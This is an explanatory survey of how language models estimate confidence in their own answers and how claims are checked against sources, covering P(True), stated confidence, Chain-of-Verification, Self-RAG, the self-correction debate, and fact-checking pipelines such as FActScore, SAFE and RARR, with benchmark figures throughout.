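After the model answers that the Harrow Vale library opened in 1911, a program can show it that answer and ask whether it is right. This is called self-reflection. It can produce either a confidence score, leaving the answer unchanged, or a new answer, which may be better or worse than the first. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model can be fairly good at ranking its answers and still make them worse when it rewrites them.

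### The probability of "True"

The best-known score of this kind is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, offers the options "True" and "False", and stops where the model has to pick one. The program then reads the probabilities of the two options instead of letting the model write. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, divides by the total for the two options:

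$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

Suppose the model, when shown 1911, gives "True" a probability of 0.63 and "False" 0.27. P(True) is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. This is lower than the raw confidence of 0.82, but the model still rates the wrong date as more likely true than false.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and word prediction. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 0.5 for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

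A model has trouble spotting its own mistakes because it tends to write answers that it already rates as likely. Models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking whether one was correct. In their example, the model judges the answer "James Monroe" to the question of who was the third US president. The sampled answers also include Thomas Jefferson twice, which gives the model an alternative to compare with Monroe. Showing the samples helped considerably with short answers and less with programs and long solutions.

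Later results are mixed. Phalod tested small open models on two multiple-choice sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) gave Qwen2.5 7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the length-normalised score. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, P(True) raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and lowered TinyLlama 1.1B's from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means that TinyLlama tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. This may be because a model that has learned a misconception also endorses it when asked. Prompting Qwen2.5 1.5B to audit the answer, instead of asking whether it was correct, raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Plain sequence likelihood, which needs no second prompt, was often the better score on that set.

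On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found P(True) close to useless, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) but 0.812 when it stated its confidence as a number.

### Stated confidence

Measuring a model's stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) contains the model's full answer, the question "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" and an instruction to reply with a number from 0 to 100. With other prompts, the model gives its answer and the number together.

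The method looked promising at first. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models with preference training. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews later, broader evaluations, which found that models were systematically overconfident and that the choice of prompt had large effects.

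One weakness is that models give few distinct confidence scores, often high ones. If nearly every answer gets 95, no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to round to multiples of 5, as people do, although reasoning models did so for only 61.1% of their answers. Confidence also varied too little with difficulty.

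Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave recent models a short quiz that required reading values from images of charts and tables.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 96.1% | 89.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8 |

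The quiz was easy for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated, as it does here, even if it always reported a confidence of 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported about the same confidence but made five times as many mistakes.

A better test includes questions that the model should be unsure about. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions that are kept private. Some require exact calculation or reasoning about moving objects, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some can't be answered by anyone who wasn't there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).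 Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave almost every answer a confidence either near 25% or above 80%. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but did not improve further with the high setting (0.121).

Good results on one set of questions do not carry over to another. On *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, had an ECE of 0.391 there. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's confidence was within 0.008 of its accuracy at its highest confidence level but off by as much as 0.5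 at another.

Even badly calibrated probabilities can be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave its probability of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, which means it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, and only two of the 42 it rated between 0.50 and 0.59. A recalibration map could correct the probabilities, and even without one, the ranking would help someone decide which problems to attempt first.

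The evidence for stated confidence is weaker for agents on long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The agents also became overconfident late in a run, but this did not show when the researchers pooled all the steps.

### Chain-of-Verification

A confidence score leaves the error in place unless the system acts on it. Chain-of-Verification, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), tries to remove errors by having the model question its own draft. It has four steps:

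1. **Draft:** The model answers as usual.
2. **Plan:** It reads the question and the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
3. **Answer:** It answers those checking questions.
4. **Rewrite:** It writes a new response, using the draft and the checking answers.

For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York City lists Hillary Clinton. When a checking question asks where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her. The model could already give her birthplace but did not use it when writing the first list.

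The third step works best when the prompt leaves out the draft, because a draft that places Clinton in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the checking question. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions. In the joint version, the model writes the checking questions and answers in one pass, with the draft in the prompt. The two-step version removes the draft while the model answers, and the factored version also puts each question in a separate prompt. The last version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the checking answer with the draft.

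The table shows results for Llama 65B without retrieval. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of all correct items that the model listed. For biographies, an automatic checker with access to documents measured the share of supported facts.

| Method | Lists from Wikidata, precision | Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | Questions with several answers, F1 | Biographies, supported facts |
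|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factored with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. Much of the improvement came from deleting content. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The trade-off was better for biographies, where the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, a loss of roughly four unsupported facts and half a supported one.

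The method depends on the model answering narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. On the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions (precision of 0.22 against 0.19 on the category lists), apparently because models tend to agree with whatever the question states. P(True) also puts the answer in the question, so it may have the same problem.

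Chain-of-Verification cannot supply a fact the model never learned. PerplexityAI, a search-based product, still did better on very rare subjects. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside data.

### Self-RAG: training a model to mark its own text

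In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write assessments into its output as it generates, using extra tokens added to its vocabulary. One type of token indicates whether to retrieve documents. For each retrieved passage, a second type marks whether it is relevant, and a third marks the new sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the passage. A fourth rates the response's usefulness from 1 to 5.

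Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of marker, then trained a critic, based on Llama 2 7B, to imitate those labels. The critic inserted markers and passages into about 150,000 training examples. A second Llama 2 model learned from these to predict both the text and the markers, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers questions.

In use, the model searches if the probability of the "retrieve" marker is above a threshold, normally 0.2. It writes a candidate sentence $y$ from each passage $d$, and the program scores each candidate:

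$$f(y, d) = p(y \mid x, d) + s_{\text{relevant}} + s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{useful}}$$

Each $s$ is the probability of the best marker of its type, divided by the total probability of all markers of that type. Suppose the passage from the town history leads to "It opened in 1921", with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The three marker terms add up to 2.25. A passage about the school library leads to "It opened in 1908", with scores of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.80, and its marker terms add up to 1.70. Both sentences match their passages, so they differ only in the relevance score.

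The fairest comparison is with a Llama 2 7B model trained on the same examples without markers or passages, and given retrieved documents only when tested. Self-RAG answered 54.9% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for the Llama model, and judged 72.4% of public health claims correctly, compared with 64.3%. On ASQA, which asks for long answers to ambiguous questions, Self-RAG included slightly fewer of the reference answers (30.0% against 31.0%), but 66.9% of its citations were accurate, compared with 5.0%. The citation gap is partly due to training, since the Llama model was never trained to write from passages.

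Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. Training without retrieved passages, or without the critic's markers, made results much worse. Always using the top search result greatly lowered scores on PopQA and ASQA, and ignoring the support marker when choosing sentences hurt ASQA. Giving that marker more weight made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

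### The dispute over self-correction

Both of these methods concern facts. For reasoning, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revising without outside feedback usually makes answers worse. They asked models to solve a problem, look for faults in the solution, and answer again. In the version shown in the last column, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revisions as soon as the two matched.

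| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

Earlier studies had reported gains like those in the last column. But a system that can check against the correct answer doesn't need the model's answer, and the check prevents the main failure, which is replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculates the cost of a month's yogurt, then reports a mistake in the calculation when told to find problems with its answer.

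Part of the drop in accuracy comes from telling the model to find problems. When Huang and colleagues instead asked Llama 2 to verify whether its answer was correct and explain, its GSM8K accuracy fell only to 58.0% after one review, but no wording they tried improved accuracy.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" raises two further objections to earlier work. First, reviews use extra computation that could generate more samples instead. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. Second, some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In a task that required writing a text using a list of concepts, self-correction had raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. Telling the model at the start to include all the concepts gave 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

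Outside feedback does help models correct their answers, and Huang and colleagues agree. Running a program against tests shows the model where its code fails, and a search result or calculation can contradict its answer. Training is another way to bring in outside information. Self-RAG learned its judgments from GPT-4, and NOVA, Liu and colleagues' method for stating confidence about retrieved passages, trains the model on examples selected using the correct answers. These results show that training can improve a model's judgments, but they don't show that a model can repair its own reasoning unaided.

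The most direct reply comes from tests of newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 without outside feedback and found that revision improved average results on every set of tasks. Two sets, SAT problems and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), show how different the underlying changes can be. In SAT problems, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to do but easy to check by substitution. HLE contains expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The shares of answers lost and fixed are calculated from the study's counts.

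| Model | SAT accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | HLE accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 50% | 10% → 13% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 74% | 11% → 14% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 1% | 68% | 14% → 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% → 83% | 1% | 58% | 17% → 24% | 52% | 19% |
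| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97% → 100% | 0% | 100% | 34% → 35% | 27% | 16% |

The SAT results show real self-correction, since the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed at least half of the wrong ones. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers. Accuracy rose only because so many first answers were wrong, and switching to another option at random might have raised it as much. These figures fit Huang and colleagues' explanation that models cannot reliably tell whether their reasoning is right.

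Across the subtasks of a third set, BBEH, revision helped more where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). The strongest model gained little outside SAT. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning, before their first answer.

### When a second look adds information

Self-reflection can help without new evidence if checking is easier than solving, as in SAT problems, or if a narrow question brings out a fact that the model failed to use in a longer answer. Neither condition holds for the Harrow Vale library. The model cannot check a date by substitution, and a checking question about "The library opened in 1911" would repeat the original question. The model answered 1911 in six of the ten samples, so it would probably give that answer again.

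The P(True) of 0.70 comes from the same training that produced the wrong date, so it is not independent evidence alongside the raw confidence of 0.82. It may still improve an estimate, but this needs to be checked on labelled answers.

Giving the model new information to compare with its answer is more promising. P(True) for 1911 might fall to 0.55 if the prompt includes the ten sampled answers, three of which are 1921, and to 0.05 if it includes the town history. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect on a related score, the model's trained prediction of whether it could answer a question. That score rose when they supplied a relevant source. But a model that reads the town history is no longer relying on reflection alone, and its verdict depends on the quality of the document.

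## Checking each claim against sources

A separate program can compare an answer with the town history. It needs only the answer's text and some sources, so it works on any model's output. It can also check a long answer one statement at a time.

### From an answer to scored claims

Suppose the model writes two sentences: "The Harrow Vale public library opened in 1911. Edith Marlow designed it, and the town hall too." A checking system then takes four steps:

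1. **Split:** It breaks the answer into claims that each state one thing, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. For example, "it" becomes "the Harrow Vale public library".
2. **Find evidence:** It searches for passages about each claim, or reuses the passages that the model had when it answered.
3. **Score:** A scorer compares each claim with each passage and returns a support score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the passage backs the claim.
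4. **Act:** It keeps claims with high scores and corrects or deletes the others.

Suppose the search finds the town history, which gives the year as 1921 and names Marlow as the library's architect. It also finds a page about the town hall that doesn't mention an architect.

| Claim | Support score | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Vale public library opened in 1911 | 0.05 | The town history gives 1921 | Correct the date |
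| Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Vale public library | 0.93 | The town history names Marlow | Keep |
| Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Vale town hall | 0.08 | No page names the architect | Delete, or search again |

After 1911 is corrected to 1921, the claim gets a support score of 0.95. The final answer is "The Harrow Vale public library opened in 1921. Edith Marlow designed it."

The scores of 0.05 and 0.08 are close, but the town history contradicts the date of 1911, whereas no page has information about the town hall's architect. Some scorers give both cases the same label. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of the best-known scorers, uses "unsupported" for both because contradictions were rare in its test data. A system that corrects claims as well as deleting them must therefore search the passage again for a conflicting statement.

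When there are several passages $D_1, D_2, \dots$, the usual rule gives a claim $c$ the best score that any of them produces:

$$s(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

As with the passage-usefulness score, a claim needs only one good passage to score high, so a single page with a misprint can give a false claim a high score. If an old guidebook misprinted the year as 1911, the claims for 1911 and 1921 would both score about 0.95.

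A support score measures only how well a passage supports a claim, so estimating the probability that the claim is true requires weighing the score against other signals.

### What the scorers learn from

The simplest scorers are entailment classifiers, the kind of model that semantic entropy uses to group answers. They learn from labelled pairs of texts. ANLI, a common training set, includes many pairs that earlier classifiers got wrong. But these pairs rarely resemble a language model's claims, which may combine several facts and depend on sentences far apart in a document.

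AlignScore (2023) was trained on a wider range of tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's developers converted data from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation, into pairs of a context and a claim. To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text into sentences. It takes each sentence's highest score against any chunk, then averages those scores. Averaging can hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the text scores 0.89. A system that corrects individual claims therefore needs the score for each sentence.

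MiniCheck's developers concentrated on harder examples. For each fact in a claim, they used GPT-4 to write two sentences that support the fact only when combined. If the claim says that a library opened in 1921, one sentence might say that it opened a year after the railway station, and the other that the station opened in 1920. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences and another version with one of them missing, which no longer supports the claim. A second method started from real documents and removed sentences one at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI. A later version with seven billion parameters was trained on data generated by Llama 3.1 405B, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

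Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, uses its own scorer, HHEM, to run a public leaderboard. Each language model on the leaderboard summarises more than 7,700 articles, and HHEM scores each summary against its article. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, whether it scores 0.49 or 0.02. Vectara's description of the leaderboard does not disclose HHEM's training data.

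A general language model can also act as the judge without being trained specifically for the task. The model receives the document and the claim in its prompt and judges whether the document supports the claim. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models in *Verifying the Verifiers* and found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one. OpenAI's o1 with examples did best, ahead of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

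In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of writing text. Their developers built them for more than fact-checking, but the models now score highest on the main shared test.

### Accuracy on a shared test

That test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People labelled each claim by whether a given document supports it. About 78% of the claims have support, so a scorer that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The test therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

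$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims rejected}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

A system that accepts every claim now scores only 50%. The 2024 version of the test had ten of the 11 datasets, so the table gives averages over those ten as well as the official 2026 averages over all 11. The 2026 figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

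| Checker | Tested | Parameters | Training examples for checking | Ten datasets | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment classifier | 2024 | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | – |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | – |
| GPT-4 as judge | 2024 | – | None | 75.3% | – |
| Clef, a decision model | 2026 | 27 billion | – | 78.2% | 79.0% |
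| Nimble v4 max, a decision model | 2026 | 27 billion | – | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore, which combines three models | 2026 | – | None | 78.7% | 79.5% |

In 2024, MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at checking claims against sources, though it was trained on a small fraction of the data used for AlignScore. Checking the test set with MiniCheck cost over 400 times less than with GPT-4. Cost matters because one biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

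Since then, progress has been slow. The best result on the ten datasets is only about three points above GPT-4's from 2024. The top of the 2026 ranking is effectively a tie, because GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. (Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore.)

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test data. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from these 11 datasets and three others, and found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16%. In one ambiguous case, the claim called Manchester United the "Red Devils", and the document did not explain the nickname. After the researchers corrected or removed these examples, o1's score without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a measure that weights both labels equally. MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank fell from second to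 fifth of nine checkers. The cleaning may have favoured general language models, since the researchers looked for bad labels only where at least one of four such models disagreed with the label, though they left those four out of the ranking.

An average can also be a poor guide to how a checker would behave in use. GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its component models alone accepts 89.1% and rejects 66.6%. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which sources support 90. At its average rates, GauntletScore would flag about eight of the ten unsupported claims and about 16 supported ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims would be supported. Deleting all the flagged claims would raise the share of supported claims from 90% to 97% but remove about a quarter of the answer's claims. A rule for how many claims to delete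 to meet a guarantee has to account for the supported claims lost.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built an early pipeline of this kind to evaluate biographies. They split each one into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would have been too coarse. For an answer $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

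$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The formula rests on three assumptions: no one could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. These assumptions suit Wikipedia biographies fairly well, but would not suit news reports that conflict with each other.

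Human checkers found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's facts and 42.5% of those from the older InstructGPT. Their work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. InstructGPT split the text into individual facts, a search found relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model judged each fact true or false. Without the passages, ChatGPT labeled 82.1% of InstructGPT's facts true, nearly twice the human checkers' 42.5%. Adding the passages lowered its figure to 47.6%.

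The best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human totals, but close totals are weaker evidence that a checker judges single facts correctly. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller LLaMA-based checker, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its totals were too high. The smaller checker made more mistakes, but they tended to cancel out. Errors that cancel do no harm when ranking models, but a system that relies on the same judgments to delete claims would remove some supported claims and keep some unsupported ones.

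SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that it uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and Serper, a service that returns Google results. The model turns an answer into self-contained claims. For each claim, it writes a search query, uses the results to write the next one, and gives a verdict after five searches. An answer can score well on FActScore by making only a few safe statements, so SAFE's developers added F1@K, which also measures whether an answer gives as many supported facts as people prefer.

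The choice of source seems to affect counts of unsupported facts more than counts of supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure on Wikipedia instead of Google, and its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's. The correlation was lower for unsupported facts, at 0.82, perhaps because a fact missing from Wikipedia may appear elsewhere on the web.

### RARR: correcting the text

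FActScore and SAFE evaluate an answer without changing it. An earlier system, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), also revises the answer. RARR prompts a language model, PaLM 540B, to write questions covering everything in the text that needs checking. RARR then searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant excerpt of about four sentences. The model writes out the answer implied by the text and the answer implied by the excerpt. If the two disagree, it identifies which words in the text conflict with the excerpt and makes a small edit. RARR rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

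In one case, a passage gave 2016 as the year an Indian government commission submitted its report. RARR found a page dating the report to November 2015 and changed only the year. The library answer needs this kind of correction.

Human annotators judged what share of sentences the evidence fully supported before and after editing.

| Text | Before | After | Original intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
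| PaLM's answers to Natural Questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning on StrategyQA | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| LaMDA's replies in conversations | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

After RARR's edits, well over half of the sentences still lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and its searches worked poorly for general statements such as "Video games require electricity." Another editor scored higher than RARR for support on Natural Questions, at 48.3%, but it preserved the original intent in only 16% of passages, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence.

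Corrections can also introduce errors. A passage correctly said that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which airs reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but didn't change the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. After correcting a claim, a system should recheck any other claims that depended on the original version.

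### Reading the cited document

Serper returns only short excerpts of web pages. The evidence needed to settle a claim may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that SAFE may therefore reject a true claim because the excerpt lacks the evidence, or accept a false one because the excerpt is ambiguous.

The HalluHard benchmark tests models on questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code, and requires citations. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this mistake.

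For non-coding questions, HalluHard's judge first uses a language model to extract claims that come with a citation. For each claim, a planning model writes a search query, receives five results and chooses which to open in full, usually up to two web pages and one PDF. It then decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again, up to five times. The program cuts the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words at most. GPT-5 mini uses these blocks to decide whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If the evidence is inconclusive, a model with its own web search takes over.

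To test the judge, two postgraduates spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels they settled on, and how often the postgraduates agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Whether the source exists as described | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE and the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
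| OpenAI model with web search and the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge and the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One human and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading full documents seems to help, as expected, in judging whether the source supports the claim. But the lead over SAFE is about seven claims, and claims from the same answer often share a source, so much of the lead could be due to chance. The judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search.

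HalluHard's judge fails a claim if a source backs only part of it, and counts a legal citation with the wrong year as a failed source. Some of the claims it counts as hallucinations may therefore be mostly true, which probably contributes to the benchmark's high error rates.

### How claim checks fail

Claims can lose their meaning when a program takes them out of context. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation." When a language model read the benchmark statements without their documents, it rated about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Rewriting claims to restore their context did not improve accuracy in *MiniCheck*'s tests. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy in judging them did not change, while MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. The documents in those tests already covered the right subject, so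 a scorer could infer what "this" meant. A search engine has to find the right document first, and a query for "It opened in 1921" could return a page about any building.

Splitting claims further can also backfire. In the same tests, breaking sentences into atomic facts raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 and made checking two to four times as expensive. One likely reason is that a sentence passes only if all its facts pass. If a scorer accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it accepts a sentence with four supported facts only 81% of the time. The evidence for splitting a paragraph into sentences is stronger. On news summaries several sentences long, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, given each summary whole, caught 21. Checking smaller claims also shows where the error is and makes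 the search more specific.

Checkers often treat missing evidence as evidence that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from the search product PerplexityAI that human checkers had marked unsupported. For seven, the checkers had relied mainly on Wikipedia's omission of something it would be expected to mention, such as an actor's part in a film. In another case, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul* because his Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the page about *Românul* does. For the claim that Marlow designed the Harrow Vale town hall, "not found" would be a more accurate label than "false", and another search might settle the question.

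Sources can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect scorer will approve a claim that repeats the error. One of the 30 facts concerned the awards a producer won for a film. A Wikipedia table correctly listed one, but text on the same site listed several. The wording of a search can also favour sources that agree with the claim. Gao, Dai and colleagues searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches and found an article repeating it. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article naming South Carolina.

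Choosing the evidence carefully may matter as much as choosing the checker. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. The models struggled to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, but did better with curated evidence.

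### Similarity is not support

Some methods need less computation because they measure whether an answer resembles the retrieved passages, without testing for entailment. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) examined one that builds a graph for each answer, with a point for the question, each passage and each longer sentence of the answer. The method links a passage to the question, a sentence or another passage when their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.4.

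Shen computed five measures from the graph: the share of sentences linked to at least one passage, the share linked to none, the average share of passages linked to each sentence, the share of sentences connected to the question by a path, and the similarity of linked passages to one another. A combined score uses the first four. If the method works, answers without hallucinations should score higher.

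They did for three Llama 2 models, but the opposite held for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got the maximum score because its wording closely followed the passages. Across all six models, a classifier using the five measures had an AUROC of only 0.556.

A system that applied the Llama rule to GPT-4 might therefore trust the wrong answers. The strength of the reversal is uncertain because GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, so its 146 test answers probably included about six hallucinations. Even for the Llama models, the score was barely better than chance. The library example shows the underlying weakness, since "The library opened in 1911" and "The library opened in 1921" would have very similar embeddings.

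### Adding more judges

If one judge is unreliable, a system can take a majority vote among several. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that errors can then fall exponentially. Suppose each judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $q$, where $q$ is below one half, and the judges err independently. The probability $Q(K)$ that a majority of $K$ judges accepts it satisfies

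$$Q(K) \le e^{-2K\left(\frac{1}{2} - q\right)^2}$$

With $q = 0.25$, the exact probability falls from 25% with one judge to 10.4% with five and 1.2% with 17.

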